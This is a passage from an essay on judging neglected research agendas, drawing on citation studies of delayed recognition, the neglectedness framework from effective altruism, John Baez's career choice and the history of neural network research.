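To find out how often small agendas turn out to matter, someone would have to list all the small agendas in a field at some date, say 1980, using only what people knew then, and find out what became of each one. Nobody seems to have done this, but researchers have followed other kinds of work in this way.

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) tracked 101 articles, published in six major journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly stated that their findings promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the findings had led to a randomized trial, and 19 to a trial with favourable results. Five had led to a licensed product, and doctors used only one of the five extensively. This is a low rate for work that experts had judged good enough for a leading journal. Ideas that nobody noticed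 presumably do worse.

Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, followed research communities, which are closer to agendas. They used citations to sort the scientific literature up to 2012 into about 90,000 communities, each a group of papers centred on a research problem. They counted a community's growth as exceptional if its share of the world's papers rose by more than 8% a year, measured from its previous peak to a date three years ahead. Of the 27,302 communities with at least 20 papers in 2013, 1,177 (4.3%) grew this fast.

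When Klavans and colleagues predicted the growth of research communities, the number of papers in a community added almost nothing to the forecast once they accounted for how recent its papers and references were, how close it was to its peak, and how often it appeared in leading journals. Whether a small agenda is already growing is therefore a better predictor of its future growth than its size. Growth is only a rough guide to importance, though, because passing fashions can grow too.

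Communities in decline rarely recovered. Among communities at their peak in 2013, 18% went on to grow exceptionally, but only 4 of the 13,150 that had peaked more than five years earlier did. Part of this gap comes from how exceptional growth was defined. A community at its peak had to increase its share by about 26% over the three years, while one that had peaked six years earlier had to reach double its old record. On the easier test of setting a new record, 3.9% of the communities that had peaked more than five years before 2011 succeeded in 2012.

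### Papers that succeed late

Papers are easier to track than agendas because databases record when each paper is cited. Van Raan called a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then attracts many citations.

Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, found about 4.3 million medical papers from 1980 to 2007 that averaged at most one citation a year in their first five years, excluding self-citations. These were nearly two thirds of all medical papers, so early neglect is normal. Only 5,247 of them, or about 1 in 800, averaged at least five citations a year over the next five years. Of the late successes published in 2000, 57% ended up among the most-cited tenth of that year's medical papers.

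The table uses counts from van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) to show how a neglected physics paper's chance of late success changes with the length and depth of the neglect. Late success means averaging at least five citations a year over the five years after that period.

| Average citations a year during the neglect | Chance after five years of neglect | Chance after ten years of neglect |
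|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 16,600 | 1 in 118,000 |
| At most 0.5 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 10,100 |
| At most 1 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 3,100 |

Another five years of neglect makes a paper three to seven times less likely to succeed later. In medicine, the drop seems to have become steeper over time. Among papers from the early 1980s, about four times as many succeeded after five years of neglect as after ten, but among papers from 1998 to 2002, the figure was eight. Spectacular revivals are rarer still. In van Raan's 2004 data, doubling the number of later citations required to count as a revival makes revivals about 100 times rarer.

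An evaluator can reasonably use these figures to respond to the Mendel syndrome. When a scientist says that an ignored paper is ahead of its time, the claim is usually false, and it becomes less likely to be true the longer the paper is ignored.

### The beauty coefficient

Any count of sleeping beauties depends on how many years of neglect and how many later citations the definition requires. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) avoids choosing such thresholds by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient B.

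Let cₜ be the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication, and suppose its best year is year m. Draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication, c₀, to its citations in its best year, cₘ. The height of the line in year t is

ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t / m

and the beauty coefficient is

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = m

Each year in which the paper's citations fall below the line adds to its score. Dividing each shortfall by that year's citations gives it more weight when the paper had few or none.

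For example, van Raan and Winnink describe a paper with 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 9, 10 and 15 citations in its first ten years, and slightly fewer after that. Counting from year 0, its citations peak in year 9, so the line rises by 15/9, or about 1.7, each year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
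| Height of the line | 0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| Added to B | 0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The total is 24.6, and nearly all of it comes from the years with few or no citations. If ten more years without citations had come first, B would be about 95. B is 0 for a paper whose citations peak in the year of publication or the year after.

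Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers in the natural and social sciences. The top 1% scored at least 33, and the top 1,000 at least 318. The highest score, 11,600, belonged to a 1906 paper on adsorption (the way molecules stick to a surface). Its citations began rising sharply in 2002. Most papers had low scores, but there was no gap between the scores of sleeping beauties and those of ordinary papers.

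Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Glänzel and Garfield traced 450,000 papers from 1980 and concluded in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (The Scientist, 2004) that it was rare. However, they counted only papers that were rarely cited for five years and then highly cited over the next fifteen, which usually meant at least 50 citations. Both conclusions can be true because mild delays are common and extreme ones are rare.

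Garfield's 1980 paper on delayed recognition shows how much the definition matters. According to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025), other people had cited it only ten times by the end of 2004. It then became more popular, and it meets van Raan's criteria for a sleeping beauty. But it fails Garfield's own criteria, partly because they count self-citations and he had cited the paper 16 times in its first decade or so.

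### Other disciplines and luck

The most extreme late successes are usually cited mainly by people in other fields. Of the 1,000 papers that Ke and colleagues ranked highest for delayed recognition, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. One of the highest-ranked was a 1958 paper on making graphite oxide. Its citations rose sharply in 2007, soon after researchers found a practical way to make graphene, a related material. The paper's original readers could hardly have foreseen this. An agenda's small share of its own field is therefore weak evidence about what it could contribute to other fields.

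Much of the work that succeeds late is practical. Van Raan's 2015 study examined 389 physics papers that were little cited for ten years and then averaged at least five citations a year for another ten. He found that 53% were in at least one applied field, such as materials science, and his first results for chemistry suggested about 70%. He doesn't say how much of all physics is in these fields, so the figures don't show that applied work is more likely to be overlooked. The 389 papers did not come mainly from outsiders; MIT produced the most, followed by Cambridge.

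Some late successes may be luck. *A mathematical theory of citing*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, describes a model in which scientists choose a few recent papers at random, cite them, and copy some of their references. One simulated paper received few citations for ten years and then became popular, although nobody in the model had discovered anything about it. Simkin and Roychowdhury also report that Burrell (2005), in *Are “Sleeping Beauties” to be expected?*, used a different random model to show that chance should produce some such papers.

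Chance explains mild cases better than extreme ones. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest beauty coefficient was 30, while one real paper scored 1,722. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, scientists find old papers only through recent references, so a paper that goes a whole year without citations can never be cited again. The model therefore can't explain the few papers that became popular after five or ten years without any citations.

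Luck can matter in these cases too. The most extreme sleeping beauty in van Raan's 2004 study was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a proposed symmetry between types of particle. Nobody else cited it for ten years, and then it received 64 citations in four years. The first person to cite it was the string theorist Joseph Polchinski. He had rediscovered the phenomenon Romans described, and a colleague remembered the paper, probably because it came from their own institute. Without that colleague, physicists might have developed the idea while Romans's paper stayed forgotten.

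### What the citation studies cannot settle

As this case suggests, a paper and its idea can have different fates. An agenda also has people who can correct mistakes, find new applications and keep publishing. The citation studies therefore don't provide a base rate for agendas, even if we combine the odds for single papers. If an agenda had 100 ignored papers, each with an independent 1 in 800 chance of late success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 12%. But the papers' chances are not independent, and one well-cited paper would not show that the whole agenda mattered greatly.

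Citations are also a poor record of what scientists know and value. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper questioning whether quantum mechanics was complete is among Ke and colleagues' top 15, and its citations took off in 1994. But Niels Bohr published a reply within months of the paper, so physicists had hardly overlooked it. Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that few papers using Euler's gamma function, a standard mathematical tool, cite Euler.

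The biggest gap in this evidence is work that nobody ever rediscovered. Ke and colleagues' database contained 35.2 million papers, but they left out the 12.8 million with no citations. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), which uses a similar measure, also leaves out uncited papers. Most of these papers probably deserve to be ignored, but if some contain an important idea, citation counts won't show it. The studies measure how often neglected work is later recognized, which could be well below how often it deserves to be.

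### Choosing a reference class

Even with perfect records, the base rate would depend on which group an agenda was compared with. The same agenda could count as an ignored idea, a small agenda with competent defenders, and an agenda that experts examined and rejected. Each of these groups, or reference classes, has its own success rate, and the difficulty of choosing between them is called the reference-class problem.

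The hypothetical field of 1,000 agendas shows how large the differences can be. Of its 880 small agendas, 25 mattered greatly. Experts had examined and rejected 480 of the 880, including 5 of the 25. Suppose that 80% of the small agendas that matter greatly have competent defenders, compared with 20% of the other small ones, whether or not experts have examined them.

| Reference class | Agendas | Number that matter greatly | Chance that one matters greatly |
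|---|---|---|---|
| All small agendas | 880 | 25 | 2.8% |
| Rejected by experts | 480 | 5 | 1.0% |
| With competent defenders | 191 | 20 | 10.5% |
| With competent defenders, rejected by experts | 99 | 4 | 4.0% |
| With competent defenders, never examined by experts | 92 | 16 | 17.4% |

A critic could quote 1.0% and a supporter 10.5% for the same agenda, and each figure would be correct for a group that includes it. If the agenda has competent defenders and experts rejected it, 4.0% is the better figure because it takes both facts into account. A narrower group is generally better, as long as it contains enough cases to give a reliable rate. But a group defined by everything known about an agenda will usually contain only that agenda, so it can't provide a rate.

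Survivorship bias can also return through the definition of the class, if we use later success to decide who was a competent defender. Karikó's competence as a defender of mRNA is easy to see now that she has a Nobel Prize. A fair judge would have to identify the competent defenders before knowing who was right, perhaps from their earlier work in other areas.

The closest available data on rejected work come from medical journals. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, Kyle Siler and colleagues followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading journals. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the rejected manuscripts later appeared elsewhere. The accepted papers received more citations on average. This suggests that rejection was evidence of lower quality, although appearing in a leading journal may itself attract citations.

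However, the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. But rejected papers outnumbered accepted ones by twelve to one, so editors choosing at random would also have rejected all 14 about a third of the time. The editors seem to have been good at recognizing better papers on average, but there is no sign that they could recognize the very best. A journal's rejection is also a much weaker judgment than a field's considered rejection of an agenda, since an editor may think that a paper would suit another journal better.

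### When a few successes repay many failures

A low chance of success doesn't by itself justify ignoring small agendas, because success might be worth far more than the attempt costs. The portfolio argument is that a funder who supports many of them can expect most to fail and still come out ahead if the few successes are worth more than the total spent.

A funder who backs only projects that will probably succeed may miss the most valuable ones. EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a digest from an association of science editors, similarly concludes from Siler's study that journals that select papers in a way that improves the average may reject more of the unusual or exceptional ones.

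Suppose a serious trial of any small agenda in the hypothetical field costs 1 unit. If the agenda matters greatly, the trial has a one in five chance of success, and each success is worth 100 units. The other agendas produce nothing of value.

| Agendas the funder supports | Total cost | Expected successes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent defenders, never examined by experts | 92 | 3.2 | 320 |
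| All small agendas | 880 | 5 | 500 |
| Rejected by experts | 480 | 1 | 100 |

Supporting the 92 unexamined agendas that have competent defenders returns about 3.5 times the cost, even though more than 96% of the trials fail. The funder needs a large portfolio, because with only ten of these trials there would be a 70% chance of no success. Supporting every small agenda would lose money, and supporting the ones that experts rejected would lose most of the money spent on them. So the argument works only for a funder who can tell, at least roughly, which agendas have better prospects.

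It can be hard to predict even roughly which research will grow. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that only about 10% of the groups of papers ETO's earlier forecasting model flagged as likely to grow exceptionally did so. ETO has since replaced that model with one that performed much better in tests.

The portfolio argument also depends heavily on the assumed value of a success. If each success were worth 1,000 units instead of 100, even the rejected agendas would return twice their cost. Anyone who can choose this value can therefore justify funding anything, even a perpetual motion machine, by assigning success a high enough value to offset its tiny chance.

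Supporters of all 880 small agendas can make the same argument, so a funder with money for 92 of them cannot use it to choose among them. The argument is a good reason to set aside part of a budget for unlikely projects. Supporters who want some of that money still need evidence that their agenda has a better chance than other small agendas, or an estimate of its value that outsiders find credible.

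## Small share as a reason to join

Supporters of a small agenda often argue that so few people work on the problem that one more will make a real difference. Critics cite the same headcount as a reason for newcomers to stay away. Both can be partly right, because a headcount is some evidence of how much a solution would be worth and of how much work others have already done towards it.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

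This argument is especially common in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Its members often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, devised this framework and used it in 2016 when it made risks from AI a priority. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours, in its guide *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, defines the three factors so that multiplying them gives the good that one more person would do.

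Suppose two problems would each be worth 1,000 units to solve. Ten people work on the first and 1,000 on the second, and adding 1% more people to either would solve 0.05% of it.

| Factor | Definition | Agenda of 10 | Agenda of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 10 units | 10 units |
| Tractability | Percentage of the problem solved by 1% more people | 0.05 | 0.05 |
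| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in people from one newcomer | 10 | 0.1 |
| Product | Good done by one newcomer | 5 units | 0.05 units |

The percentages cancel when we multiply the three factors, so the product is correct by definition for any problem where we can estimate all three. Here the newcomer does 100 times as much good on the smaller agenda, entirely because it is more neglected.

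The calculation assumes that 1% more people would achieve the same amount on either problem. In other words, it assumes that the total value of the work grows as V·ln(n), where n is the number of people and V combines importance with tractability (V = 50 in this example). The next researcher then adds about V/n, the slope of the curve.

Some evidence supports logarithmic returns. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that a field with many unrelated problems will show roughly logarithmic returns over a reasonable range, because people take the best and easiest opportunities first. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred the same curve in 1978, after observing that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while spending on science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States follow a similar pattern.

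But Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at the start of a field, where many small agendas are. He cites a study that found logarithmic growth in mature fields and growth with the square root of the number of contributors in young ones. On a square-root curve, a newcomer would add 10 times as much to an agenda of 10 people as to an equally important one of 1,000, instead of the 100 times as much that a logarithmic curve implies.

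Whether returns diminish can depend on the units used to measure them. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a 2018 forum post by sbehmer, questions the usual assumption that returns diminish. A comment below it uses the example of computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year.

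### Counting the headcount twice

The factor of 100 also assumes that the two agendas are equally important, but size is some evidence of importance. In the first hypothetical field of 1,000 agendas, learning that an agenda was small lowered the chance that it mattered greatly from 5% to 2.8%, which is 57% of the original chance. If we reduce V in proportion, a newcomer to the agenda of 10 still adds 57 times as much as a newcomer to an agenda of 1,000 with average importance.

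Even an advantage of 57 times is too high if the observer knows nothing about the larger agenda except its size. Being large raised an agenda's chance of mattering greatly to 20.8%, so the small agenda's expected importance is 14% of the large one's, and the advantage falls to 14 times. The table repeats the calculation for all three hypothetical fields.

| Important agendas that are small | Chance that a small agenda matters greatly | Chance that a large agenda matters greatly | Newcomer's advantage on the small agenda |
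|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 (size unrelated to importance) | 5% | 5% | 100 times |
| 25 of 50 | 2.8% | 20.8% | 14 times |
| 5 of 50 | 0.6% | 32.1% | 1.8 times |

A small headcount therefore both lowers V and raises 1/n. The second effect is larger in every example here, though only slightly in the bottom row. The estimates are also rough. 80,000 Hours considers the comparison between two problems a close call if they differ by less than a factor of about 30, and only the top row exceeds that.

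In the middle row, the answer also depends on why the agenda is small. If experts examined and rejected it, its chance is 1.0% and the advantage falls to 5 times. If they never examined it, the advantage is 24 times.

The 2018 post reaches a similar conclusion with a general model. It divides V into a part the donor can judge and a part the donor cannot see. If other funders chose causes at random, the hidden part would be unrelated to funding, and neglected causes would have their full advantage. If other funders know something the donor doesn't, the hidden part will tend to be lower for causes with little funding. If those funders are rational, equally well informed and share the donor's values, the advantage disappears, because they will already have equalized marginal returns across causes.

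With logarithmic returns, V/n is the same for every agenda when the number of people on each is proportional to V. An agenda as tractable as another but a hundredth as important would then have a hundredth as many people. In that case the allocation premise holds exactly. The critic's argument and the supporter's therefore cannot both be strong in the same field, because the more reliably a field gives important work a large share, the less a newcomer gains by seeking out an agenda with a small share.

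The post also notes that 80,000 Hours had given nearly the same tractability score to all the problems it rated. If other funders are at all well informed, neglected problems should on average score lower on tractability. With nearly equal scores, neglectedness has more influence on the ranking than it should.

### Caring about different things

A newcomer can avoid some of this difficulty by finding a cause of the neglect unrelated to the agenda's merits. The computer scientist Paul Christiano described one in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014). Suppose society distributes funding so that an extra dollar does equal good everywhere, by society's values. Someone who cares more about one outcome than society does will then get proportionally more good, by her own values, from a dollar spent on it than from a dollar spent elsewhere. For example, a person who cares ten times as much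 as average about animal suffering should expect work against it to be about ten times as effective as other work.

In this argument, the gain from joining a small agenda depends on how much more the newcomer values it than the field does, not on the ratio of headcounts. Suppose a field puts 10 people on one agenda and 1,000 on another because it values the first a hundredth as much. A newcomer who values the first a tenth as much as the second gains 10 times as much by joining it as by joining the second, even though the second has 100 times as many people. Many of the economists who wanted more research across disciplines may be in this position, if they care more about the findings than about publishing in leading journals.

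Christiano limited the argument to options that society is almost willing to fund. An option that nobody seriously considers may be arbitrarily bad, and many tiny research agendas are like this. He also pointed out that the right comparison is with the investor who cares least about the cause, and that this person may be quite unlike the average member of society.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "neglected". In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) distinguishes three meanings. It can mean that extra resources would support especially promising work, that the speaker cares about the cause much more than society does, or that few people or dollars go to it. A newcomer wants to know whether a cause is neglected in the first sense. The other two are easier to measure, but Oesterheld argues that they matter only as proxies for the first, and that using them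 requires knowing how quickly returns diminish on the problem. In the earlier example of two problems, a ninth person on the more important one would have added less than a ninety-third person on the other.

### When one more person adds little

If nobody can make progress on a problem, V is zero, and so is V/n, however few people work on it. Ageing may be close to this case. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of the world's ill health to ageing in some way and says that only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its causes. One reason is that many scientists think the problem is very hard. Anyone who looks for important problems that few people work on will find many like this.

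The claim that neglected problems are usually intractable is most convincing when a solution would make its discoverer rich or famous, since people would already be working on the problem if it were tractable. It is less convincing when the people who would benefit have little money or influence. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of neglected tropical diseases, such as parasitic worm infections. These diseases affect about a billion people and are far easier to treat than cancer, but they rarely affect the rich.

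Some agendas achieve little until they have a critical mass of people, as in Kitcher's model. A new subject may need instruments, shared methods and people who can teach them before a newcomer can contribute much. EA Forum's *Neglectedness* summarizes a 2020 argument by Saulius Šimčikas that neglect may stop being an advantage when almost nobody works on a cause, because whoever starts must do the setup work. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish, but allows that they may increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. The agenda of 10 is well within that range, so the factor of 100 relies on the part of the logarithmic curve that its advocates are least confident in.

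Suppose the agenda of 10 will produce nothing until it has 30 people, and will then produce 60 units. An eleventh person who joins alone adds nothing, but 20 who join together add 3 units each, compared with 0.05 for a newcomer to the agenda of 1,000. A funder who can pay for all 20 should therefore ignore what the eleventh would achieve alone. A single newcomer has to guess whether others will follow. If her joining raises the chance of reaching 30 by a tenth of a percentage point, she adds an expected 0.06 units, slightly more than the 0.05 she would add to the large agenda.

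In a competitive industry, firms with increasing returns can expand, cut their prices and take customers from rivals until their returns start to diminish. According to the 2018 post, research institutes probably can't do the same, because donors can't easily tell which of them would become more productive if they grew. A good agenda could therefore stay below its threshold for years. But 80,000 Hours points out that the first people to try a problem learn how tractable it is, which is valuable even if they make no progress.

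Work outside an agenda can also reduce what a newcomer adds. According to 80,000 Hours, most progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical researchers studying something else. If an agenda has 10 researchers but another 990 people are in effect working on the same problem, the next researcher adds V/1,000 and the advantage of joining a small agenda is gone. As the conference data on AI safety showed, a count of one community can miss most of the work on a topic.

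Supporters sometimes make a similar mistake by combining the importance of a broad problem with the headcount of a narrow agenda. Only a few dozen people work on MOND, for example, but many others study the motions of galaxies. 80,000 Hours tells its readers to use the same definition of the problem for both factors. It also assumes that even an obscure problem receives at least $1 million, unless a thorough search has shown otherwise.

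### John Baez's choice

The mathematician John Baez faced this question in his career. He had worked on quantum gravity and on higher category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. According to *John Baez on Research Tactics* (Muehlhauser, 2014), concern about climate change led him in 2010 to switch to more practical topics and start the Azimuth Project, a collaboration of scientists and engineers on environmental problems.

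Baez (2011) interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky in *This Week's Finds (Week 313)*. Yudkowsky was working on what he called friendly AI, an early name for much of what is now AI alignment. Baez said that advanced AI might come too late to help with the mass extinction of species, and that he was trying to decide what to do himself. Yudkowsky replied that people choosing a cause have to think consciously about its scope and their marginal impact, because their feelings don't reflect either. He gave the example of an imaginary charity for rare diseases in cute puppies, which would appeal to people despite the diseases' rarity. Presumably few researchers would study such diseases either, so neglect alone can't be enough reason to join a field.

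Yudkowsky compared the marginal impact of working on environmentalism, which had millions of people, with that of working on friendly AI, which had "practically no one". He said that if ten people had been working on the environment and millions on friendly AI, he might have sent the next dollar to the environment. Under V/n, for the same V, the marginal impact is 100,000 times greater in a field of ten people than in a field of a million. Yudkowsky also thought the survival of intelligent life mattered vastly more than whether 80% or 95% of other species survived this century.

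Yudkowsky multiplied scope, marginal impact and Baez's comparative advantage to conclude that Baez should not go into environmentalism. The weak point is tractability. Yudkowsky acknowledged that some people would question whether anyone could work effectively on AI. He also argued that not knowing how to solve a problem is different from knowing that it will take a long time. He was right, but this means only that the tractability of friendly AI was unknown, which makes the product of the factors unknown too.

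Baez called this "Ably argued!" and went on working on environmental problems. In a comment on *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, he said the interview had helped him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense", though some readers concluded that he had ignored the argument. He said it only made sense for him to do something new, and that it should involve mathematics because he had spent 40 years getting good at it. He added that he might prefer a high chance of doing a small amount of good to a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount.

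A reader asked Baez about the point that millions of people already work for the environment. Baez replied in *What To Do*, in April 2011, that a great many people were leaving these problems to everyone else. He thought his project was at least trying something unconventional, and its most visible part was a theory of networks that might help people understand complex systems.

So Baez accepted the argument from neglect but applied it to a narrower topic. Millions of people worked on the environment, but probably very few were developing the mathematics of networks for it, and the smaller number is more relevant to what he could add. His skills also mattered, since 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, which is as large as most of the headcount advantages calculated above. Baez's approach can mislead, though, because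 almost any topic has few people working on it if we describe it narrowly enough.

Yudkowsky's argument has also weakened as people have joined the field. If ten people worked on friendly AI in 2011 and about 600 full-time technical researchers worked on AI safety in 2025, V/n has fallen to a sixtieth of its 2011 value, assuming V stayed the same. But V may have risen, since researchers can now experiment on powerful AI systems that did not exist in 2011.

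### Important because ignored

Some supporters go further and infer that an idea must be important, or even true, because the field ignores it. This is the reverse of the critic's fallacy. A small n makes the next person's contribution larger but doesn't increase V. In the hypothetical fields, an agenda's small size would raise its chance of mattering greatly only if researchers kept more than 90% of the important agendas small, and so avoided important work even more than they avoid trivial work. Supporters who believe their field does this need evidence.

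Readers can easily mistake a true statement about neglected problems for its converse. 80,000 Hours tells readers that the most pressing problems "are probably in areas you've never considered". This could well be right, because 80,000 Hours defines pressing problems as those where an extra year of work would do the most good. But it doesn't follow that a problem the reader has never considered is probably pressing, since most small agendas matter little.

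An idea that nobody works on calls for even more caution. V/n is undefined when n is zero, so the formula can't rank such ideas. In the 2018 post's model of well-informed funders, every cause that receives money has the same marginal value, and the causes that receive none are worse. Real funders miss things, but someone who supports an unfunded idea should be able to say what those funders missed.

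Being ignored is no better evidence that a theory is true than that it is false. If physicists would ignore a radical theory whether it was right or wrong, their silence is not evidence either way. A supporter who blames the silence on prejudice still needs a reason to believe the theory.

Supporters who count a small share as a reason to join should also count growth as a reason to look elsewhere, unless they learn something new about the agenda from that growth. In the logarithmic model, joining an agenda that has grown from 10 people to 1,000 is worth as much as before only if V is now 100 times as large. The arrival of 990 people might justify raising the estimate of V that much if most of them examined the agenda carefully before joining, but not if they joined because their colleagues had.

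## Neural networks, continental drift and cold fusion

Neural networks, continental drift and cold fusion each had few supporters for years, and a critic could have cited this as evidence that each mattered little. Neural networks now dominate research on artificial intelligence, and geologists accept that continents move. Cold fusion still lacks an experiment that other laboratories can reliably repeat.

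### The perceptron controversy

A neural network is a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds the results, and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. The network learns from examples by adjusting its weights when it gives a wrong answer. The rival approach, symbolic AI, tried to make computers reason by giving them explicit facts and logical rules.

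In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed a neural network called the perceptron with US Navy funding. One version had 400 light sensors and learned to recognize simple images. Neural networks were not a small agenda then. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, the perceptron's leading critics, wrote that "perhaps as many as a hundred groups" had experimented with it.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved that networks with one layer of adjustable weights cannot perform certain tasks. A simple example is "exclusive or", in which a unit should be active when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The unit is active when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs (each 0 or 1), w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and θ is the threshold.

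- It must be inactive when both inputs are 0, so θ ≥ 0.
- It must be active when only one input is 1, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ.
- Then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit is also active when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this hidden unit is active only when both inputs are 1, and sends its signal to the output with a weight of −2. If the inputs have weights of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, the output is active when exactly one input is 1, and inactive otherwise. Researchers knew this by 1961, but they had no good general method for training a network with hidden units. Rosenblatt included this difficulty in a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962, as Olazaran (1991) notes in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis based partly on interviews with the participants.

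So this was a considered rejection by critics who had spent years on the subject, but their proofs covered only single-layer networks. Olazaran calls their view that deeper networks would also disappoint an "intuitive judgement". Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that the perceptron's potential was "still mostly unexplored".

The decline began before the book came out. A group at the Stanford Research Institute moved to symbolic robotics after its funding ran out in 1966, and Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University applied its methods to filters and antennas instead. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, favoured symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Navy's research office, told Olazaran that his office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions.

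The exact size of the imbalance is unclear. In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) cite an earlier study to say that a small group of symbolic researchers received 75% of ARPA and Air Force spending on AI from 1964 to 1974. Olazaran cites the same page of that study for a different claim, that ARPA provided about 75% of all American funding for AI in that decade, which doesn't measure the symbolic researchers' share.

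Papert later acknowledged that he and Minsky campaigned against neural networks partly because they thought the work was wasting funding and effort. Neural networks' small share of the field in the 1970s was therefore partly a result of that campaign, and anyone who treated it as further evidence for their view would have been counting the same judgement twice. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, came close to doing this in 1976, when they listed "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" among the evidence for the symbolic approach. By then, American funders had largely stopped paying for its main competitor.

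An observer in 1975 could have learned far more from the critics' reasons than from counting the researchers who worked on neural networks. The critics' proofs settled what a network with one layer could do, but whether anyone could train deeper networks was still an open question, and few people were working on it. The count also varied by country. Olazaran notes that the Lighthill report, a critical review of AI for a British research council in 1973, gave as much attention to work resembling neural networks as to symbolic AI.

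### The revival of the 1980s

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation could train networks with hidden layers. This method measures the error in the network's output, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Cardon and colleagues list earlier versions from 1970, 1974 and 1985. The mathematics for answering the main technical objection was therefore available soon after *Perceptrons* appeared, but few neural network researchers were left to use it.

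Once the method became well known, people joined the field quickly. Olazaran reports an estimate that the research community grew from 200 to 1,200 people between 1986 and 1988. A meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985 had 60 participants, and one in San Diego in 1987 had 1,500. Most of the newcomers knew little about the earlier work. At a conference in Utah in 1986, Widrow had to introduce himself because nobody recognized him.

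Many experts were still unconvinced. The cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could not explain why anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary. Tomaso Poggio, a leading researcher on machine vision, joked that a virus infected brain scientists every 20 years and made them uncritically enthusiastic about a new idea.

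DARPA, formerly ARPA, received a proposal to spend $390 million on neural networks over eight years and approved $33 million for 28 months. Part of the aim was to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other methods on tasks such as recognizing speech. This was a reasonable way to treat a disputed agenda, because it paid for evidence without committing the agency to either side.

### Many papers and little prestige

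For a period after that, different measures of neural networks' share gave opposite results. According to Cardon and colleagues, symbolic AI led in cited publications from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks clearly led from the mid-1990s. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. Multilayer perceptrons, the networks that back-propagation had made trainable, were the largest topic in the early 1990s and then gradually lost their lead.

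Yet the people who worked on these networks remember the following years as a winter. Cardon and colleagues write that institutional support was very rare from 1995 to 2007 and that conferences refused papers on the subject. A computer vision researcher told them that only five laboratories in the world knew how to train the networks. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio led a small group supported by a single Canadian institute. After a leading conference turned down their papers in 2007, they held their own meeting at a hotel and drove participants there.

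The two accounts are compatible because neural networks were a large topic in which only a tiny group was trying to train deep networks, which have many layers. Cardon and colleagues found 106,278 publications on neural networks by searching for terms such as "artificial neural network", which would also pick up papers by engineers who used a small network as a tool. They compared these with 65,522 publications on symbolic AI, so the relative position of neural networks improved as symbolic AI declined. The comparison also leaves out support vector machines, which many machine-learning researchers had come to prefer.

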